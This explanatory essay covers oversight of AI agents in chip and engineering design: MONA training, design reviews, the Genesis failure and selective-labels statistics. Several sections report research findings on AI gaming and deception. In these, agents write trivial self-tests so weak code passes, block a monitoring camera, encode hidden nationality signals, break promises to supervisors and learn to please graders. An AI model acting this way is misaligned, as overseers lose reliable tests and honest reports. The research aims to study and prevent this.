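The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight future rewards get. MONA in effect sets γ to zero and adds the overseer's approval to the immediate reward. The agent can still learn to take steps that help only much later, such as leaving room on a chip for wires that will be drawn in another stage, provided the overseer can see why those steps are useful.

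Farquhar and colleagues prove what the agent has an incentive to control under each method. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing, which in turn affects a reward the agent is maximising. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state that its action directly affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The action still changes later states, but the agent isn't maximising any reward that depends on them. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick for a later stage, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer now.

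### An agent that writes its own tests

In the experiment closest to staged design, an AI agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution in the first step, and wrote the solution in the second. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, with 1,149 problems, and kept 500 of them for evaluation.

A separate, fixed copy of the model graded each test from 0 to 1 on whether the input was allowed and the expected answer was correct. It did not check whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The agent's reward for its solution depended on how many of its own tests the solution passed, with a small penalty for each character of code. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

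The researchers trained the agent ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the solution also influenced how the agent learned to write tests. They then checked the solutions against higher-quality hidden tests.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the higher training reward but worse solutions. After about 500 training steps, the agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the agent's program returned the list unchanged. Each test was valid and correct, so the grader gave no penalty. Leaving out the sorting command also shortened the program by eight characters, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a fixed answer.

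The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. Its training reward was lower, but its solutions did better on the hidden tests and kept improving. Under both methods, agents tried the trick during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened it.

On a problem about capitalising words in a sentence, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was already using only single words or an empty string as test inputs while its solutions were still improving. The MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. A reviewer who read the tests might have noticed this difference before it showed up in the scores.

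The result is harder to generalise because the researchers told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer". It was already good at such problems, and they wanted to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what Gemini learned. Without it, Gemini still learned the trick under ordinary reinforcement learning, but learned nothing new under MONA.

MONA also prevented reward hacking in the two other experiments. In one, a language model had to make loan decisions without using applicants' nationality. In the other, a simple simulated agent could block the camera that monitored its work.

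### A test bench for a queue

Chip designers face the same problem when one agent writes both a circuit and its *test bench*, the program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs. Suppose an agent has to design a queue that holds up to 16 packets of data while a slower part of the chip catches up. It writes the test bench first, then the hardware code, and earns a reward if the circuit is small and passes.

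A thorough test bench fills all 16 places in the queue and then tries to add another packet. If a test bench never stores more than eight packets at once, a queue with only eight places passes every test, even though each test is correct, and needs about half the storage. In use, this smaller queue would lose data whenever a packet arrived while eight were still waiting for the slower part.

The table gives some possible rewards, with γ set to 1.

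| | Thorough test bench | Weak test bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's approval of the test bench | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Later reward for the circuit | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total under ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total for the first stage under MONA | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the weak test bench, even though the reviewer prefers the thorough one. MONA instead favours the reviewer's choice, which the circuit then has to pass.

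Now suppose the reviewer doesn't notice that the weak test bench never fills the queue, and gives both test benches 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours the weak one by 0.3, while MONA favours neither. MONA can remove the incentive for a trick that the reviewer can't detect, but it doesn't create an incentive to write the missing tests. If the reviewer likes short test benches and gives the weak one 0.95, MONA will also train the agent to write weak ones.

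### What the argument depends on

MONA addresses only tricks that need at least two steps. In the programming experiment, the agent could have cheated in the second step alone by writing code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A chip agent could do the same with a test bench, even a thorough one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect, and they advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. That is difficult in engineering, where one stage may involve thousands of decisions. If a reviewer approves a whole chip layout as a single step, any scheme that fits within the layout stage is a single-step trick.

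The approval also has to be well informed. In theory, if the approval of each step equals the reward an expert would earn from that point on, a MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. Real reviewers can't predict rewards that accurately, as the study of 43 research ideas showed. Random errors in approval do limited damage because they partly cancel out over many training examples. However, if reviewers consistently preferred impressive but impractical proposals, the agent would learn to produce them.

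An AI trained with MONA also misses useful strategies that the overseer can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find such moves safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Few measures of a design's quality are as reliable, but some are reliable enough that missing these strategies would matter. A chip layout with an odd arrangement of memory blocks might look poor to an engineer and still be the fastest after routing. MONA is most useful where the measure of success is easy to game and an engineer can judge the individual steps.

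Removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have learned bad behaviour earlier, and that a step that wins approval may accidentally set up a later trick.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Training might also teach an agent the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such an agent is hard to tell apart from one that cares about the task itself.

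Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

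Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool during a coding task. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

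Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's rate by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The same method worked on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original versions conflicting beliefs about a harmless choice of programming style. The grader's supposed preference shifted the style of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. The documents never mentioned cheating, so training the model to cheat seems to have taught it a broader tendency to please the grader.

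This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, but it comes from one training run of one model family and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training on documents might also have changed the models in other ways. The study did not use MONA, which rewards approval directly and so might teach an agent to please its approver.

An AI that tends to please its grader would make approvals at a gate harder to interpret. If a CAD agent leaves proper clearances because it expects a reviewer to measure them, the reviewer can infer little from its good record on clearances about features it expects nobody to check. Reviewers could look for this by occasionally inspecting features outside the usual list, without telling the agent which ones.

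### Better approval can bring the incentive back

Showing reviewers what happened next can improve their predictions, but under MONA it can also undo the protection against reward hacking. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tied approval more closely to results by approving each summary of an application according to the decision that a separate, fixed model made from it. The reward hacking returned. The agent was no longer coordinating with its own later decisions, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to the hints.

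They list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows how each one applies to the queue's test bench.

| How the reviewer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the test bench would help if the reviewer finished the design personally | Rejects plans that the reviewer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Depends on the reviewer's foresight |
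| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the design in a simulation and uses the result | The agent can steer the reviewer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish it in a simulation | Allows any trick that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish it for real | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

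They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third shows that the overseer has to predict whether the queue will work in the chip, rather than its final score. Someone who predicted the score perfectly would approve the weak test bench, because it does lead to a higher score.

In chip placement, a team might give up a lot of accuracy by avoiding results. Given Chen and Han's findings, an overseer who approved layouts on estimated wirelength alone would give the agent almost no useful guidance on timing. Running the router first would help a great deal, but it would make approval depend on what a later stage did with the layout. The tone of a summary can't affect a router as it did the loan model, but the router makes errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

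Farquhar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which training counts the rewards from a fixed number of later steps and relies on approval for everything after that. In their simulated camera task, agents that looked further ahead generally performed better but also found the trick more often. A chip team could let the placement agent learn from routing results but not from sign-off. How far ahead the agent could safely look would depend on how easily it could game each stage, and the experiments don't show how to work that out.

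Another option is to teach the reviewer from the results of past projects without rewarding or penalising the agent for those results. This keeps the agent's current reward separate from the consequences of its current design, but it relies on the old results being trustworthy. If earlier agents wrote weak test benches and their circuits passed, the reviewer would learn from the records that weak test benches lead to success. Results from a laboratory load test, or from a chip running its customer's software, are safer to learn from because the agent had no part in setting the test. But these results arrive late and only for designs that someone built, so it is harder to estimate how well a reviewer predicts outcomes.

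None of the three MONA experiments involved engineering design. The two with language models had only two steps, and the third, which was longer, took place on a small grid. A chip project has many more stages, several agents and a specification that may change. Farquhar and colleagues leave the comparison of approval methods in realistic settings to later work. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of that time, and to consider MONA where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and monitoring might miss some. Writing test benches for a chip about to be manufactured could be such a case, and an experienced engineer can judge much of a test bench by reading it. Placement is a much less promising use, because engineers can tell so little about a layout's speed before routing.

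## Design review and what an approval should establish

Most organisations make their most expensive approvals at a *design review*, a formal examination of a design at a set point in a project. Entry criteria list what the team must finish before the review can start. The team then presents its evidence, such as drawings, calculations and test results, to reviewers who did not produce the design and don't report to the people who did. The reviewers judge the evidence against agreed success criteria and record each problem as an action for someone to complete. Somebody must have the authority to stop the project, because otherwise the review is only advisory.

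An approval should establish that the next stage can safely build on the design. It doesn't have to guarantee that the finished product will work, but it should show more than that the design passed its producer's own checks.

### NASA's preliminary and critical design reviews

NASA's current systems engineering requirements apply until July 2028 (NASA, 2023). A spacecraft goes through a series of reviews between first concept and launch, and two of them deal most directly with the design.

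At the *preliminary design review*, reviewers decide whether detailed design can begin. The team must already have reviewed the lower-level parts and either resolved the problems from earlier reviews or planned how to resolve them. It must also supply a preliminary design that meets every technical requirement or has a waiver, along with plans for assembling, verifying and validating the system. The reviewers then work through 21 success criteria, checking, for example, that each requirement traces back to the mission's goals, that enough spare mass, power and memory remain, and that someone has properly assessed any design reused from an earlier mission.

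The *critical design review* comes before full-scale manufacture, so it roughly corresponds to approval at tape-out. By then the detailed design must be ready, the descriptions of how parts connect must be good enough to build from, and the test plans must be complete. The team also lists every part whose failure alone could cause serious harm and gives a reason for accepting each one.

Both reviews are forecasts, because nobody has built the design yet. Reviewers have to find that it "is expected to meet" its requirements, so the team's method for checking the forecast matters a great deal. The 2023 revision requires teams to settle their verification and validation plan by the preliminary review. The previous version required the results but set no deadline for the plan. A plan agreed on early is harder to weaken later, when time and money run short.

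NASA also funds some of the reviewers separately from the project. These engineers, who hold *technical authority*, must agree to how the team handles each problem. A senior official then signs a memo to complete the review, and decides at key points whether the project can enter its next phase.

The requirements still leave a lot of room for judgement. A project can pass with unresolved problems if it has a timely plan to close them, and NASA expects projects to adapt the criteria to their size and risk. This is sensible, since a small instrument doesn't need the same scrutiny as a crewed spacecraft. But it means two projects can pass a critical design review after showing quite different things.

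### Medical devices

The United States has required design reviews for many medical devices since 1997. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) describes a major change to the rule, effective 2 February 2026. The agency based its requirements on the international standard ISO 13485:2016, made risk management an explicit duty and introduced a new inspection process.

*Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, follows an imaginary portable device through the design process. The designers write its target weight as 3 lb ± 1 kg, notice the mixed units and correct it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The device they design weighs 3.2 lb, which meets the requirement. But at the design review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device along with other equipment, so it adds a requirement that the device fit in a standard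 emergency bag.

To verify the new design, the team packs the device in sample bags and checks the size and weight. To validate it, Coast Guard crews carry production units at several locations and report back. When the company later decides the device should fit in a life-vest pocket, it has to review, verify and validate the change before introducing it. The review was useful because someone questioned the requirements.

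The 2026 change may have weakened one protection. The old US rule required each review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The ISO standard instead calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, which Tartal summarises as "an appropriate team". Companies can still include an independent reviewer, and many probably will. But the written requirement was useful because people who worked on a design tend to see what they intended when they read its drawings.

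Tartal also cites the FDA's original case for regulating design. The agency concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44 per cent of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. That is a judgement, not a measured effect. Design was still among the most frequent causes of recalls from 2003 to 2012, when the rule was in force, though there might have been more such recalls without it.

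### Do reviews find faults?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long advised teams to have at least 90 per cent of their engineering drawings ready by the critical design review. In 2002 it compared several weapons programmes on this measure. The AIM-9X missile had nearly all its drawings ready and stayed close to its planned cost and schedule. The PAC-3 missile had about a fifth ready, went far over budget and ran years late. The F/A-18E/F fighter had roughly half ready and still met its targets, probably because it built on earlier versions of the same aircraft.

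These few programmes can't show that better reviews caused the better results. A team with a difficult design will usually have fewer drawings ready and overrun later, whatever the reviewers do. Counting drawings also doesn't show whether they are correct.

*Formal inspections* of software provide more direct evidence, because people count the faults. A few colleagues read a design document or program closely, log each fault and check the repairs. Michael Fagan, who developed the method at IBM, reported in 1976 that inspections found 82 per cent of the known faults in one business program. The true share could be lower, since some faults may never have been found.

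Later work suggests that most of the benefit comes from careful reading before the inspection meeting. Lawrence Votta of AT&T reported in 1993 that only about 4 per cent of faults were first found at the meeting itself. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk studied programmers on a training course who reviewed their own work. The programmers found nearly two-thirds of the faults in their designs and more than half of those in their code when they reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer, and a smaller share when they went faster.

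Reviews can therefore find many faults when reviewers have time to read the actual design. This is less certain for a large hardware project, where a review board may see only slides about the design.

### The Genesis capsule

NASA's Genesis spacecraft collected solar wind particles for more than two years. When its capsule returned to Earth in September 2004, the parachutes didn't open, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 311 km/h. The *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* traces the failure to four switches, each a little smaller than the metal band on a pencil.

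Each switch contained a weight on a spring. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, the weight should have compressed the spring and closed a circuit at three times the force of gravity. When the force dropped below that level again, the circuit should have opened and started the parachute timer. But the designers had drawn the switches the wrong way round, so the force could not push the weights towards their contacts.

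The switches were in two separate electronics units, either of which could have released the parachutes. This redundancy protected the capsule against a broken switch but not against a design error that all four switches shared. Technicians had installed the switches as the drawings showed, so comparing the hardware with the drawings would not have revealed the error.

Lockheed Martin built the capsule and based its electronics on those of another mission, Stardust. According to NASA, the engineers needed more functions than the Stardust design offered, and they moved the switches to a different circuit card as part of the redesign. The written requirement mentioned "descending X axial deceleration" but had no diagram or coordinate system to show which direction that meant on the new card.

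The mistake then got past several reviews and checks.

| Review or check | Why it missed the mistake |
|---|---|
| Peer review and drawing approval | Apparently nobody who understood the whole landing system took part |
| Critical design review of the electronics unit | It covered 148 pages of charts in four hours, with little technical detail and no significant discussion of the switches |
| Comparison with Stardust's drawings | The electrical engineer who did it lacked experience with complex mechanical drawings |
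| Verification of the parachute requirement | The analysis discussed the capsule's stability, and two engineers who checked it didn't notice that it verified nothing about releasing the parachute |
| Outside "Red Team" review, June 2000 | The team had three days, and its power specialists trusted the reused design |
| Second Red Team review, October 2000 | The landing group recommended checking the parachute trigger with the electronics group, but nobody had to complete the action |

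The critical design review allowed about a minute and a half per page, which was enough time for reviewers to follow a presentation but hardly enough to check a drawing.

The project had planned to spin the unit in a centrifuge, which would have shown whether the switches responded in the right direction. The comparison with Stardust's drawings replaced this test. Managers could have learned of the change from one line that appeared at two management reviews. It described the test approach as validated, the test as now part of the unit test, and a "separate test" as unnecessary. But the unit test checked only whether the circuit could carry current. Managers assumed that some other test would check the direction, and nobody later remembered discussing the line.

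NASA found that many people trusted the electronics because they believed Stardust had already proved the design. The project also had a capped budget and few systems engineers, and the chief systems engineer held three jobs at once. Several systems engineers could reasonably have been responsible for the switches, but each thought somebody else was.

After a crash, the one line that mattered is easy to pick out from hundreds of pages. The board is rightly cautious about most of the reviews, concluding only that a more detailed one might have found the error. The centrifuge test would have been a much more reliable safeguard because it didn't depend on someone reading a drawing correctly. Most of the solar-wind samples seemed likely to be usable despite the crash, but that was due to the recovery team.

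### What the next stage needs to accept

*Acceptance* is the decision at the receiving stage that the work handed over is fit to build on. Liu and colleagues organise their survey of 115 chip-design agent systems around handoffs between stages, and point out that the producer's success is not enough to establish acceptance.

Suppose an agent rewrites a netlist to make the circuit smaller, then passes it to the team that will place and route it. The team also needs the constraint file, which sets the clock speed and other timing targets, and the library that describes the available cells. It needs the results of the checks, along with a record of which versions of the files and tools produced them. If the new circuit no longer behaves like the original, the team should reject it, however much area it saves.

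A netlist can also be correct but unusable. For example, the agent may have used cells from a library version that the layout team doesn't have. The agent's tools would report success, but the layout team's tools would stop with an error or, worse, continue with the wrong timing data.

An out-of-date constraint file can make a correct timing check useless. Suppose an agent uses an old file that sets the clock period at 1,250 picoseconds. The slowest signal takes 1,100 picoseconds, so the circuit passes with 150 picoseconds of slack. But the customer has asked for a faster chip, and the current file sets the period at 1,000 picoseconds. Under that constraint, the same signal arrives 100 picoseconds late and the circuit fails.

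Some checks remain valid after the change. For example, a test that the new netlist behaves like the old one doesn't depend on the clock speed. If there is a record of which files each check used, the receiver can repeat only the checks that the change affects.

Software can do much of this automatically. With every report, it can store a *hash* of each input file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The receiving tool then compares these hashes with those of the current files and rejects the report if they don't match. But this doesn't help if both teams use the same outdated file because nobody entered the customer's request.

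Most published agent systems don't attempt the hardest handoffs, which require converting one stage's design into a form that a later stage has to accept. By Liu and colleagues' count, only 16 of the 115 systems do this. Another 63 start from human instructions or documents, and 36 improve or check something within one stage. Reported success rates therefore come mostly from checks close to the stage where the agent worked, and a receiving team should be careful about treating them as evidence that a later stage would accept the design.

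### More drafts and fewer explanations

AI can produce designs much faster than people can review them. Suppose an engineer has 20 hours a week for reviews and needs four hours to examine a draft properly, which is enough time for five drafts. If AI tools increase the number of drafts to 50 a week, the engineer has only 24 minutes for each.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards testing and checking. The survey measures scientists' impressions and doesn't cover engineering reviews, but the same bottleneck seems likely wherever drafting gets faster and testing does not.

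It usually makes more sense to review five drafts properly than to glance at 50. Automatic checks can choose the five, though they will discard some good designs. Losing a good draft matters less than it used to, because an AI can quickly replace it, while a bad design that gets through may waste months of work. The limit should apply before drafts reach reviewers, so that they don't feel obliged to approve faster when the queue grows.

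Reviewers also have less explanation to work with when an AI produces the design. An engineer can usually describe why a memory block sits in one corner and which alternatives failed. In *LLMs in Digital EDA*, Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) examined 46 papers on language models in chip design and estimated that the systems' autonomy was increasing by 8.8 per cent a year and the explainability of their decisions by 5.8 per cent. They based these figures on their own qualitative rankings, so the finding that autonomy is growing faster is more believable than the exact rates.

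Asking the AI to write a rationale only partly solves this. Even experienced chemists can misjudge what guided their choices, and a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. A reviewer should prefer testable reasons. If an agent reports that it moved a block to shorten the slowest path, an engineer can compare the timing before and after. A log of the options the agent tried and the tool results it received would be more useful than a polished explanation.

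The most serious change is that the system under review may write much of the evidence. Liu and colleagues note that generated tests can inherit the generator's interpretation of the task. If an agent misreads a specification, it can write a faulty circuit and a test bench that accepts the same fault. Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2 per cent of designs that passed their test benches failed *formal equivalence checking*, in which software tries to prove that a design matches a reference for every possible input. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a specification can leave certain behaviour open. Still, a report of passing tests is weak evidence unless the reviewer knows how the tests were chosen.

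People wrote misleading summaries long before AI did, as the line about the Genesis centrifuge test shows. But an agent can produce thousands of tidy reports, and reviewers may stop looking behind them. A few precautions would help:

- Someone other than the drafting agent writes the most important tests, preferably before the design exists.
- The receiving team reruns a sample of checks on its own computers, using its own constraint files.
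- The review package begins with any test that the team or agent removed, replaced or weakened since the last review.

The last precaution is cheap and would have put the missing centrifuge test in front of Genesis's managers.

### The FDA's guidance on AI credibility

The FDA proposed a more formal approach in January 2025, in draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. The draft proposes seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer, describes exactly how it will use the model and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

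The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without close monitoring. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. If doctors monitored everyone and used the model only to schedule their rounds, much weaker evidence would be enough.

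The guidance does not bind companies, and it excludes drug discovery. A company that uses AI to pick a target or design a molecule, as Insilico Medicine did for rentosertib, does not have to show the FDA that the AI was credible. The guidance would apply if a company used a model's toxicity prediction as evidence that a drug was safe enough for human trials. The exclusion is reasonable for the FDA, which can judge the molecule from laboratory, animal and human tests. But it leaves the company's own early gates, where AI has the most influence, without such a standard for the AI's credibility.

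Engineering teams could borrow the risk assessment. An AI model that predicts timing has little influence if a team only uses it to decide which layouts to route first, because routing will soon correct its errors. Using its prediction to skip a sign-off check gives it a great deal of influence, and the team should then demand far better evidence.

### Do reviews become ceremony?

Many engineers complain that design reviews turn into performances, with a crowded room, a long slide deck and an approval that everyone expects. The Genesis board largely agreed, calling NASA's technical reviews "too superficial and perfunctory" and linking weak reviews to several other mission failures. A review that passes everything may be worse than none, because people check less carefully themselves when they believe someone else has looked.

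The board wanted existing reviews to last several days and to examine drawings and analyses instead of charts, but it did not recommend holding more reviews. Specialists in every relevant field would have to attend, and the same reviewers would follow a project from start to finish. The board advised against relying routinely on late Red Teams, which rarely have time to learn a project well enough to help. It also wanted reused designs to get the same scrutiny as new ones.

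NASA's current requirements include some of these ideas. Projects must track actions until someone verifies that they are complete. The preliminary review covers reused designs, but the critical review has no matching criterion. It is hard to know whether such changes have made missions safer, because NASA flies few missions and each is different.

Written rules can also become a formality. The Genesis project already required a formal change request before anyone altered how a requirement would be verified. The engineer responsible for the electronics didn't file one, and nobody stopped the work. Another paperwork rule would probably have made little difference unless someone had the time and the duty to enforce it.

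The inspection studies suggest that protecting reading time and measuring what reviewers find would be a more practical remedy. A team could put known faults into a few drafts without telling the reviewers which ones. If the reviewers caught 12 of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. AI can create realistic faults with little effort, including subtle ones such as a reversed switch or an old constraint file. People would still have to choose some of the faults, because an AI may leave out the kinds of mistake it doesn't recognise. The team would also need a reliable list of every planted fault so that it could remove them all before the design moved on.

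## Learning from results that come late and only for approved designs

Reviewers who catch planted faults show that they can read a draft carefully. To find out whether their approvals predict success in use, an organisation has to compare past decisions with how the designs later performed, but it usually has outcomes only for the designs it approved. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for a case, and labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. In the paper's main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

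Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983 on medical tests. Researchers could check the accuracy of those tests only in patients whom doctors had chosen for a more definitive test.

### Wrongful rejections leave no record

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. If an officer granted a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer refused a loan that the AI would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

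A design gate also yields no results for the drafts it rejects. Suppose a gate approves 20 of 100 drafts and 12 of the 20 succeed. If all 80 rejected drafts were bad, the gate approved every good design, and its true positive rate is 100 per cent. If 20 of the 80 were good, it approved only 12 of 32 good designs, or 38 per cent. The recorded results are the same in both cases. The false positive rate changes much less, from 9 to 12 per cent.

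Managers see the eight failures but not the 20 good designs they may have lost, so they have more reason to tighten the gate than to loosen it. An AI judge retrained on the results of designs it approved can drift in a similar way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and that type always succeeds. Every new result confirms the model's rule, so retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

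Drug companies face this problem with animal tests. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows how compounds dropped before human trials would have affected people. They cite an industry database in which animal studies had a sensitivity of only 48 per cent for harm in humans. That figure probably understates what the tests catch, because companies had already dropped many of the compounds that looked most toxic in animals. Several of the researchers also belong to groups that oppose animal testing.

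### Why a useful gate looks weak

Even a good gate will seem to predict poorly if a team checks it only on approved designs. Suppose scores and outcomes follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, and the gate passes the top tenth of drafts. Among all drafts, the score accounts for 0.36 (0.6 squared) of the variance in outcomes, and the other 0.64 is unrelated to it.

The approved drafts all have high scores, so the variance of the scores falls from 1 to about 0.17. This reduces the score's contribution to the outcome variance from 0.36 to 0.06, while the remainder still contributes 0.64. The score now accounts for 0.06 out of 0.70, or about 9 per cent, and its correlation with the outcome is the square root of that, roughly 0.29.

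A manager who saw a correlation of 0.29 might mistakenly scrap the gate. Examiners made the same mistake when they judged how well a test selected people by how well it ranked those it had already selected. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this a "time-honoured fallacy" in the study of examinations, according to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017).

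### Correcting for the missing designs

If the team kept the scores of its rejected drafts, it can estimate the original correlation. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula, which Thorndike devised for selection tests:

corrected correlation = *k* × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*k*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among approved designs, and *k* is the standard deviation of all drafts' scores divided by that of the approved drafts' scores. In the example, *r* is 0.295 and *k* is 2.43, so the formula gives 0.6.

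The formula removes the bias but can't replace the missing data. With 30 approved designs, a correlation of 0.295 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.07 to 0.59. Correction widens this to −0.18 to 0.87, so the gate could be anywhere from useless to excellent.

The formula also assumes that outcomes rise with scores along a straight line, with equal scatter around the line at every score. Many engineering requirements are thresholds instead. A bracket needs enough strength to carry its load, and extra strength makes little difference. If every approved bracket is strong enough, their scores will hardly correlate with their survival, and the formula will make the gate look weak even if it rejected every bracket that would have broken.

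Pass-or-fail outcomes cause another difficulty, because the size of the correlation then depends on what share of all the drafts would have succeeded, which nobody knows. Pfaffel and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes many times with plausible values, based on the pattern among the approved cases, and average the results. In their simulations this was more accurate than Thorndike's formula, but it still assumes that the pattern continues below the approval threshold.

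The simple formula is less accurate when reviewers also consider something other than the score. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a medical school that admitted students on the sum of a test score and school grades. The two were unrelated among applicants but correlated at −0.71 among the fifth who got in, because anyone with a low test score needed high grades. The test's true correlation with later success was 0.60. When a tenth of applicants got in, the simple formula underestimated this correlation by 0.14 on average, even after an adjustment for grades. A version designed for combined scores underestimated it by only 0.02. Similarly, reviewers may approve a chip layout with mediocre timing because it uses very little power.

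Some corrections can account for selection on several criteria at once, and *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies one to medical students. But these corrections need a record of each criterion, and reviewers rarely write down their hunches. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts saw. For example, if reviewers have always rejected layouts with memory blocks in the centre, there are no comparable approved layouts from which to estimate how the rejected ones would have performed.

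### Sending some rejected drafts forward

The most direct remedy is to choose some rejected drafts at random and carry them one stage further. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study that did this with learner drivers, letting people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. The results showed that one of the statistical corrections had worked well.

Suppose a gate approves 100 of 1,000 drafts, and 40 of the 100 turn out to be good. The team picks 45 of the 900 rejected drafts at random and finds that three are good. That suggests about 60 good drafts among all the rejected ones, so the gate approved 40 out of roughly 100 good drafts, a true positive rate of about 40 per cent. The team could not have estimated this rate without the sample, but with only 45 drafts sampled, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 75 per cent.

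Testing rejected designs is practical for chip layouts. At the 3.7 hours per layout that Chen and Han measured, taking 45 rejected layouts through the full flow would need about a week of computing. The team could also sample more of the near misses, where wrongful rejections are most likely, as long as it records each layout's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

Taping out a full chip that reviewers expect to fail would make no sense, and giving volunteers a drug that toxicologists have rejected as unsafe would be unethical. Even animal tests are hard to justify for a compound that nobody intends to develop. A company can sometimes learn instead from a competitor's trials of a drug against the same target.

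When nobody can test the rejected cases, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates as imperfect substitutes for observed outcomes where earlier treatment decisions kept doctors from seeing whether a patient would recover. At a design gate, the estimates should at least come from someone who didn't make the original decision.

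### Comparing two ways of reviewing

A team can also test an AI judge without approving designs its reviewers rejected. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose designs go to reviewers at random, and a lenient reviewer approves 60 of 100 while a strict one approves 40. The team has the AI judge reject the 20 it rates lowest from the lenient reviewer's 60, then compares the failure rate of the remaining 40 with that of the strict reviewer's 40. The team knows the outcomes of all these designs because they were all approved.

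D'Amour explains a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for testing whether AI advice improves human decisions. Suppose a team randomly divides 1,000 drafts between two groups of reviewers. The group working alone approves 100 drafts, of which 60 succeed. The group with AI advice approves 120, of which 66 succeed. Both groups should have started with about the same number of good drafts, so the group with AI advice rejected about six fewer good ones. It also approved 14 more bad ones. The team can compare the value of six more good designs with the cost of 14 more bad ones, though it would need far more drafts to rule out chance as the cause of a difference of six.

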